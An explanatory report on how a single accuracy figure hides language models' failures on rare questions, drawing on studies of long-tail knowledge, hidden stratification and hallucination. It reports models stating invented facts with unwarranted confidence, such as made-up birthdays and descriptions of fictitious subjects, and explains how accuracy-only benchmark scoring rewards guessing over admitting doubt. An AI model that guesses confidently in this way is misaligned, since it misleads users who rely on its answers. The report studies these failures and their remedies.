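# How reliability on frequent queries misleads users and evaluators about rare ones

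## Why one accuracy figure can hide failure on rare questions

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from text to answer questions, translate, summarise and write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, while software adjusts its internal settings whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished model can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are false statements presented as fact, which researchers call hallucinations.

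Users judge a language model by asking it questions, while specialists usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The result is normally reported as one number, the share of questions the model got right. Leading models, for example, score above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Both users and specialists see only a sample of the model's answers, and the choice of sample matters because people ask some questions more often than others.

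A few queries come up constantly, and an enormous number come up once or twice. The common ones are the head of the distribution, and the rare ones are its tail. Downey, Dumais and Horvitz (2007), in *Heads and Tails*, studied about 10 million searches by more than 250,000 people over three weeks and found that queries typed by only one person made up a significant fraction of the total. The pattern has lasted at Google, which handles over 5 trillion searches a year, according to Debbie Weinstein, an executive there. She says that 15% of each day's searches are new to the company, which works out to roughly two billion a day. A stratum is a group of questions that an evaluator scores separately, such as all those of similar frequency.

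### The arithmetic

Any overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the strata. If stratum $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the questions and the system gets a share $a_s$ of them right, then

$$A = \sum_s w_s\, a_s, \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1.$$

When the weights are shares of real use, $A$ is the traffic-weighted accuracy. On a benchmark, the weights are shares of the test questions, which may be quite different from the shares of real use.

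Take an invented system, System A, that answers the questions of some online service. The table follows 10,000 of them.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 98% | 7,840 | 160 |
| Middle | 15% | 85% | 1,275 | 225 |
| Tail | 5% | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| All | 100% | 93.65% | 9,365 | 635 |

System A answers 93.65% of all questions correctly, but only half of the tail questions. Tail questions make up 5% of the total and account for 39% of the errors. Because there are so few of them, overall accuracy would fall only to 91.15% if the system got them all wrong.

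Someone who knows only the 93.65% and the size of the tail can conclude nothing about accuracy on the tail. A tail accuracy of zero fits, provided the other questions come out at 98.6%. A perfect tail fits too, with the others at 93.3%. The general rule comes from supposing that every error falls in the tail, which is the worst case:

$$a_{\text{tail}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{w_{\text{tail}}}.$$

The bound is informative only when the overall error rate is smaller than the tail's share of questions. At 99% overall accuracy and a 5% tail, at least 80% of tail answers must be right. At 93.65% accuracy and the same tail, the bound is negative, so every tail answer could be wrong.

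The same arithmetic affects what developers have reason to work on. Raising System A's head accuracy by one point, from 98% to 99%, adds 0.8 points to the total. Getting the same gain from the tail would require raising its accuracy by 16 points. A rival system with 99.5% on the head, 88% on the middle and 20% on the tail would score 93.8% overall and rank above System A.

Engineers do set targets of this kind. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes software that stores a model's answers and reuses them when a new query looks close enough to an old one. The operator sets a limit, say 1%, on the share of all queries that may receive a wrong reused answer. An earlier design applied the limit to each query separately. Cui and colleagues apply it to the stream as a whole, and their system reuses answers 40% more often on three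 public query streams in shuffled order. But if rare queries make up 5% of the stream, a 1% limit on the whole stream would allow wrong answers to a fifth of them. Their software probably makes fewer errors on rare queries than that, since it sends queries it scores as risky to the model for a fresh answer.

### A measured case from radiology

In medical imaging, this effect is called hidden stratification, a term from the 2019 paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues. They examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it catches, was 0.981 over 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 0.911 on cervical fractures, which were 13% of the cases, and 0.900 on subtle fractures,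 which were 6%. The model therefore missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. The subtle group had only 38 fractures, about four of which were missed, but the difference was statistically significant.

Their second example, a model for spotting collapsed lungs, is more worrying. Its overall AUC was 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) In 80% of the positive cases, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for patients without a drain. The model was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The larger group dominates the overall AUC much as it would dominate a simple weighted average, although AUC is not one.

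The groups are called "hidden" because they had no labels, so no one could have computed separate scores until the radiologist sorted the images. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes the standard practice as splitting results by whatever the hospital has recorded, such as age and sex, and tests software that searches for badly served groups without labels. The operator of a question-answering service has an easier job in one respect, because it can count how often each query arrives, but an outside evaluator usually has no log of queries to count.

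### Three meanings of "rare"

A count of queries measures only one kind of rarity. Writers on this subject often run together three properties of a question:

- *Rare in use*: few people ask it.
- *Rare in training text*: the fact or name it turns on seldom occurs in the text the model learned from. This is its training frequency.
- *Difficult*: it is hard to answer even for someone with the relevant facts to hand.

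Each can occur without the others.

| Question | Rare in use? | Rare in training text? | Difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 4,317 plus 2,582? | Yes | No | No |
| Who won last night's cup final? | No | Yes | No |
| Will there be a recession next year? | No | No | Yes |

How often people ask a question is an imperfect guide to whether a model can answer it. Perhaps no one has ever typed a particular sum, and it may not appear in the training text, but the text contains many worked additions, which are all the model needs to solve it. Millions of people may ask about a cup final that took place after the model's training text ends. Many people also ask whether a recession is coming, and economists have written about the question at length but still get it wrong.

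A rare query can express a common need. Downey and colleagues classed a query as tail if it had not appeared in the previous week of their data. When people reworded a common query without clicking on any result, half of the new versions were tail queries. These people still wanted the same information but asked for it in unusual words. Google's figure of 15% for new searches therefore overstates how much of what people want to know is new. A language model that handles paraphrase well might answer the reworded query as well as the common one.

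The three properties tend to go together, so it is easy to treat them as one. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their research survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. They treat low frequency in text as necessary but not sufficient, and point out that a fact that is rare on the web at large may be basic in materials science or contract law. The radiology study also shows that rarer cases are not always harder for a model. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), and did very well on images with surgical hardware, which made up 11% (0.98). The common disease had faint visual signs and unreliable labels, problems unrelated to how often it appeared.

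A finding about one kind of rarity does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a model that does badly on questions about people its training text seldom mentions may still do well on questions that users seldom ask.

### Trust and reliance

Research on how people respond to machines distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is taking the agent's advice or acting on its answer. Trust guides reliance, according to *Trust in Automation*, particularly when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, and language models fit that description fairly well.

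*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of work on language models in software engineering, stresses that trust does not directly determine behaviour, and that a person's trust is no evidence that the model is reliable. A programmer may paste in code from a model they distrust to meet a deadline, while another may trust the model and still run every test. Asking people to rate their confidence in a system therefore measures something different from counting how often they accept its answers.

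*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with AI assistants, uses "over-reliance" for following a system when it is wrong or worse than a human, and "under-reliance" for ignoring it when it would have done better. Accepting every answer from System A is reasonable for the frequent questions that make up most of a user's queries, where 2% of answers are wrong, but reckless for rare questions, where 50% are wrong.

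### The two claims

The first claim is that success on common questions leads users to trust answers to rare ones too much. The second is that it inflates the scores evaluators report. For either to be true, the system must be less accurate on rare questions than on common ones, and the user or evaluator must miss the difference and apply their judgment of the common questions to the rare ones.

The gap in accuracy between common and rare questions will differ by model and subject, but it can be very large. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Whether good answers to common questions mislead users about rare ones also depends on how users decide what to trust. They might notice the bad answers, or the system might flag its doubt or decline to answer. They might also trust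 the system on capital cities but check it on medieval bishops, in which case its good record on capitals does no harm. Bengio and colleagues describe users who trust wrong answers because the wording is fluent and confident. If fluency alone explains this trust, people would overtrust answers about rare things even without seeing good answers about common ones. The overreliance would then be real, but the claim that good answers to common questions caused it would be false.

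Whether a score is inflated depends on the target distribution, the mix of questions it is meant to represent. If System A's 93.65% is meant to describe the service's actual traffic, it is exactly right. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as an estimate of accuracy on tail questions, or applies it to users who ask more of them. The same system would correctly answer 72.7% of questions from a researcher whose questions are 40% head, 10% middle and 50% tail. An evaluator who publishes the accuracy for each stratum lets readers choose how to weight them.

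Benchmarks could give rare questions too little weight or too much. Badhe and colleagues argue that widely used ones lean heavily towards common knowledge, because their makers draw questions from standard exams and from trivia based on Wikipedia. A benchmark full of deliberately obscure questions would make a system look worse than its users find it. Disappointing results in practice can also have causes other than rare questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably. Some of that gap may arise because the tests give rare cases too little weight. But a model may also have seen the test questions during training, and tests leave out many of the complications of real work. Either could produce a gap even if the system answered common and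 rare questions equally well.

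## How well current models know popular and obscure facts

Models do worse on rare questions about people, places and events than on common ones, so their success on common questions can mislead people. Models have improved greatly since researchers first measured this gap, but the gap was still large in the leading models that Google researchers tested for a 2026 study. One of Google's models failed on about 5% of facts from widely read Wikipedia pages and 21% of facts from rarely read ones, even when it could reason before answering.

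### The first measurements, in 2022

The evidence goes back to 2022, when language models were much weaker. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in a model's training text that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), got 25% of trivia questions right when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

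The researchers ran two checks on whether the rare questions were simply harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many documents. This is good evidence that training frequency itself affects accuracy.

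In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure of popularity, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from their own data and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, about six million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on rare questions.

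### What a model has stored and what it can produce

A model may answer a question about an obscure fact incorrectly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test built to tell these causes apart, with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

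One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored, or "encoded", the fact. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, the same passage ends with a direct question. Four questions test whether the model can produce the fact without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, in different wordings, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson helped to form. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

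Each model answered every question eight times, and another AI model marked the answers. If $c$ of the answers to a question $q$ are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i},$$

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as known only if the model passes all four open questions. A model "recalls" a fact that it both encodes and knows.

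The researchers asked each model the open questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had not stored. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
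|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly and 11–12% even with thinking. In Google's summary of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the main obstacle for such models is now using what they have encoded, rather than encoding more. Small models store far less. Gemma 3 1B, with one billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts.

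Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from their definitions, since encoding requires only one pass out of two and recall requires four out of four. The passages in the encoding questions also average 116 words, which might let a model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to pick facts that no one could guess. The 98% figure is therefore probably too high.

### The gap between popular and obscure facts

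Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by the views of the Wikipedia pages they came from, then compared the most popular fifth with the most obscure fifth. Both groups went through the same questions, so the definitions cannot easily explain a difference between them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro follow.

| | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
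| Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled directly or with thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

The model had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts as of the popular ones, but it had much more trouble recalling them. The gap between popular and obscure facts was larger in recall than in storage for 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest, which had often not stored the obscure facts.

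Multiplying the shares in the table gives a rough failure rate for all facts, stored or not. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 16% of popular facts and 40% of obscure ones. With thinking, it failed on about 5% and 21%. Thinking reduced the gap from 24 points to 17, but raised the ratio of obscure to popular failures from 2.5 to 4.6. With thinking on, someone who asked only about popular subjects would see the model fail on one fact in 20 instead of one in six, and would have less warning that it fails on one obscure fact in five.

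These rates overstate how often a model would fail on a single question, because a model that answers three of the four questions about a fact correctly still counts as failing on that fact. The figures for thinking slightly understate failures. They count a fact as recalled if the model recalls it with or without thinking, but thinking sometimes makes a model fail to recall a fact it could recall directly.

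Thinking narrowed the popularity gap in only 8 of the 13 models. The other five had no special training in thinking and were simply prompted to reason step by step. In models with that training, thinking seems to help by bringing back stored facts rather than working out new ones. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those it had not encoded.

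WikiProfile also tested unusual ways of asking. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This suggests that putting a common question in unusual words has little effect on accuracy, though an AI model wrote the rewordings and real users' wording may vary more. Reversing the question did make a difference. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered correctly on 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article, and on 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, models did about as well in reverse, or better. A fact can therefore be well known and still be hard to get from a model when the question reverses the usual order.

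All the comparisons by popularity use page views as a stand-in for training frequency. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this using OLMo, a model whose entire training text is public. They ranked 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products by page views and by mentions in the text. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the least-mentioned entities, the correlation was only about 0.10. The sample included only the most and least mentioned entities of each type, which probably makes the 0.76 higher than it would be across the full range. Page views can still separate famous subjects from obscure ones, which is enough to compare the top and bottom fifths, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears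 more often in a model's training text.

### Fewer facts or more false ones

When someone asks for everything a model can say about a subject, a model that knows little might give a short, correct answer or a long one full of inventions. A test of this kind needs two measures. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model's statements cover. If a model makes 20 statements and the sources support 16, its precision is 80%. If the sources contain 100 facts and the statements cover 25 of them, its recall is 25%. (This is a different use of the word from WikiProfile's, where a model recalls a single stored fact.)

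Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested how well three models know popular and obscure subjects. They chose 600 subjects with Wikipedia articles and grouped them by how many statements each had in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The 200 obscure subjects had fewer than 20 statements each, the 200 in the middle group had 20 to 49, and the 200 popular subjects had 50 or more. The researchers asked each model to list all the facts it knew about each subject. Another model then compared samples of these claims with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents.

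| Model | Measure | Obscure | Middle | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's recall was more than a third lower on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Its precision was only 3.5 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance in samples of 1,000 statements. Its answers on obscure subjects therefore mostly left out more facts rather than including more false ones. DeepSeek V3.2's recall was about 10 points lower on obscure subjects and its precision about 12 points lower, so its users would get less information about them, and a smaller share of it would be accurate. Llama 4 Scout had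 low recall on both popular and obscure subjects.

Overreliance would be less worrying if every model behaved like GPT-5.4, since a missing fact usually does less harm than a false one. But in this experiment, Giordano and Razniewski encouraged restraint by telling the models that 5 or 10 facts might be enough for a less popular subject, and that they should return an empty list for an unfamiliar one. Few ordinary users add such instructions. Even with them, the models described subjects that the researchers had invented, such as the "Valdora Strait". Out of 100 such subjects, GPT-5.4 described 22, DeepSeek V3.2 described 43 and Llama 4 Scout described 91.

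Other evidence suggests that precision can fall too. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a study of longer texts written by models, GPT-5 had factual accuracy scores of 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones. Models may guess more when they have to write at length than when they can stop after five facts. The results could also differ because of changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. In Giordano and Razniewski's comparison of OpenAI models, recall rose and fell sharply from one version to the next.

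Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, take a more optimistic view. They had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles and checked a random 1,000. Of these, 433 were on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, and the web had usable evidence on 311 of them. In those 311 articles, 57.6% of statements were true, 0.6% were false, and the evidence could not settle the other 41.8%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low share of confirmed statements to a lack of coverage in the sources rather than to hallucination. That seems too generous, because sources are less likely to contradict a false statement about an obscure subject. If only a tenth of the unsettled statements were false, the false share would rise from 0.6% to about 5%.

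The checking in *Beyond Questions* has a similar weakness. Its precision figures count even a true statement as unsupported if the retrieved passages do not mention it. The model that did the checking agreed with human judges only 80% of the time. The results show that DeepSeek V3.2 does worse on obscure subjects, but they do not establish how often any model says something false about them.

### What search and extra reasoning change

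A model with a search tool does not need to have stored a fact, so search should help most with obscure facts, and in 2022 it did. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, the models were most accurate on the rarest questions, as people were. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat GPT-3 without one on the 4,000 least popular questions. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* reports that Wikipedia search results also made Llama and Qwen more accurate on rare subjects in English.

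The search tool that Kandpal and colleagues used was slightly worse at finding text about rare facts. On popular subjects, searching could make a large model less accurate, because it sometimes found a misleading passage when the model would have done better from memory. Mallen and colleagues therefore had their system search only for subjects below a certain level of popularity. These results come from older or smaller models, which search could help most.

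Extra reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Turning thinking on helped the leading models in WikiProfile considerably. *Beyond Questions* compared low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. With more reasoning, the recall of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for only 15 at high effort. More reasoning seems to have made it more likely to answer, so it produced more facts but also more statements that the sources did not support.

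The right remedy for a missed obscure fact therefore depends on the model's size. A large model has usually stored the fact and can often produce it if it reasons before answering, but a small model often hasn't stored it and then can get it only by searching.

### Which kinds of rarity matter

Rare words lower models' accuracy much less than rare facts do, at least in tests of grammar. *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (White and Arase, 2026) adapts BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To make their version, FreqBLiMP, White and Arase replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with others of a chosen frequency. "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator", and the model had to give this a higher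 probability than "Irene revitalized those procurator".

White and Arase tested four open models with one to eight billion parameters. Accuracy was only 0.4 to 2.2 points lower with extremely rare words than with common ones. It fell from about 80% on the original sentences to 73–75% after swaps using common words, but rarity cannot explain that drop. White and Arase point out that swapping words also makes sentences less natural. The models probably handled rare words well because agreement between "that" and a singular noun is a pattern found in many other sentences, and they can apply it to a noun that they have rarely seen. They have no comparable pattern for working out an obscure fact such as a bassist's name.

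Many rare questions require both a general skill and rare knowledge. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompt included the signs and symptoms. They also cite work on Indian languages in which models did worse on messages typed in the Latin alphabet than on messages in the native script, even when the models seemed to have identified what the sender wanted. The good results for reworded questions and rare English words may therefore not extend to other languages and scripts.

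None of these studies counted how often people ask AI systems about a subject. Page views are a close substitute because they count how often people look a subject up. By that measure, WikiProfile tests rarity in use as much as rarity in training text, and Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse on the facts whose pages had the fewest views. At least for encyclopedic facts, models tend to do worst on the questions people seldom ask.

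## Why wrong answers about rare facts sound like right ones

When a model gets one obscure fact in five wrong, its errors mislead more people because they often look the same as its right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have received a specific date with no hint that the model was guessing.

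Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training on text makes a model produce false statements about facts that follow no pattern, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing over admitting doubt. *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

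### Facts with no pattern

A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later training turns the model into an assistant.

A model's pretraining text contains thousands of sentences that state someone's birthday, and the model learns their form: a name, the words "was born on", a day and a month. It can apply that form to anyone. But a name doesn't help predict the date, so the model can get the date right only if the text contained it. If the text did not, the model can still guess a date, and the sentence will read as smoothly as one about Einstein because the model has learned the wording well.

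To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take the test: count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and as "false" otherwise. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

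$$\text{err} \ge 2c - \frac{v}{e} - \delta.$$

Here $c$ is the share of test statements that the model misjudges, $v$ and $e$ are the numbers of valid and false answers to a question, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. For a birthday, $v$ is 2, because "I don't know" also counts as valid, and $e$ is 364. If the text never gave someone's birthday, no method of judging can do better than chance, so $c$ is one half. Doubling it gives 1, so nearly all the dates the model writes for such people will be wrong.

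### Estimating how much the text left out

Kalai and colleagues then estimate how often a birthday question will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the text. They use the Good–Turing estimate, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200 give a birthday that the text states only once, and the other 800 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. If we shuffle the statements, there is a 20% chance that the last one is among the 200 and therefore new to someone who has read the other 999. A 1,001st statement would have almost the same chance of being new. The share of statements that occur exactly once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next one will concern a fact the text has not covered.

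In the argument's best-known example, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text. The errors fall on birthdays that never appear in the text, and those that appear once only help to estimate how many are missing. The 20% is a share of statements. The share of people could be much higher, since a few celebrities can account for most of the statements.

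The full result includes some corrections. If $s$ is the share of $N$ training statements whose fact appears exactly once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

With $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, this guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million statements and 8% for a million. For 1,000 statements, it guarantees nothing. So "at least 20%" is a rounded figure that roughly holds only for very large texts.

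The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every birthday in its training text and picks a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is also close to 20%, so no proof could raise the lower limit on the error rate much further. Someone who asked this model only about people in the text would see no errors, even though it would be wrong about anyone else 364 times out of 365.

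### What the limit assumes, and how a model can escape it

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one right answer, which is unrelated to the answers to other questions and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. A user who asks mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the formula gives.

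Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text and different ways of stating a fact would probably make a real model do worse than the limit. Real models also fail on facts that the text did contain, as the 2022 results for BLOOM showed. The limit does not explain every invented answer, either. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, so few should appear only once, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

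The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small. $\delta$ measures calibration, which in general means agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text.

A model that may decline to answer can avoid the errors altogether. Suppose it says "I don't know" whenever the training text did not give a birthday. In the 20% example, it would decline in a fifth of the cases where the people who wrote the text would have given a date. This departure from the text raises $\delta$ to about 20%, and the guaranteed error rate falls to zero. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because a pretrained model learns to use the phrase about as often as the text does, not specifically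 when it lacks the fact.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training after pretraining. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

Calibration can also mean that the confidence a model expresses to users is accurate. Users need this kind of calibration, which $\delta$ does not measure. A model that declines at the right moments has a large $\delta$, but its expressed confidence may be entirely accurate. A base model may correctly give each of 365 dates equal probability, but the user sees only one date, stated without any sign of uncertainty.

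### An experiment with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theory on bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They took 20,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more often than others, drew 5,000 for training, and had the model generate 5,000 records. As the share of records seen exactly once rose from 0% to 80%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to 45%.

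In a test of the role of calibration, counting some of the training records twice made the model less calibrated and reduced its false output by up to half, while the share of once-seen records stayed the same. The theory predicts this result.

The evidence from a modern language model is more limited. Miao and Kearns gave Google's Gemini invented statements in a prompt and had it produce more. False statements became more common as the share of statements seen only once rose from 10% to 90%. But when they spread repetitions more evenly, which kept that share between 70% and 90%, they found no relation. Reading statements in a prompt also differs from training on them. And a bigram model can make errors by joining half of one film record to half of another, whereas a model asked for a missing birthday has nothing to join. The experiments support the idea that rare facts lead to more false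 output, but they don't show how much more to expect from a finished assistant.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train models after pretraining partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists despite this training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

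On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the question itself states. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

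$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and to decline otherwise.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Exams for people have used penalties like these for decades. Stating the penalty in the question is new, as is applying it to the main benchmarks. Until now, such penalties have mostly appeared in specialised tests of hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines to answer.

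For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table shows results on SimpleQA when the question doesn't state a scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point.

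| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of declining. Users can do a similar check by asking a rare question twice in separate conversations and comparing the answers. This would have shown that DeepSeek-V3's answers were unreliable, since it gave three different birthdays. The check doesn't catch every error, and Gemini 3 Pro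 was still wrong on 9% of questions after it.

Stating the rule did not by itself eliminate overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment also shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one remedy, but not how much of today's guessing those scores cause.

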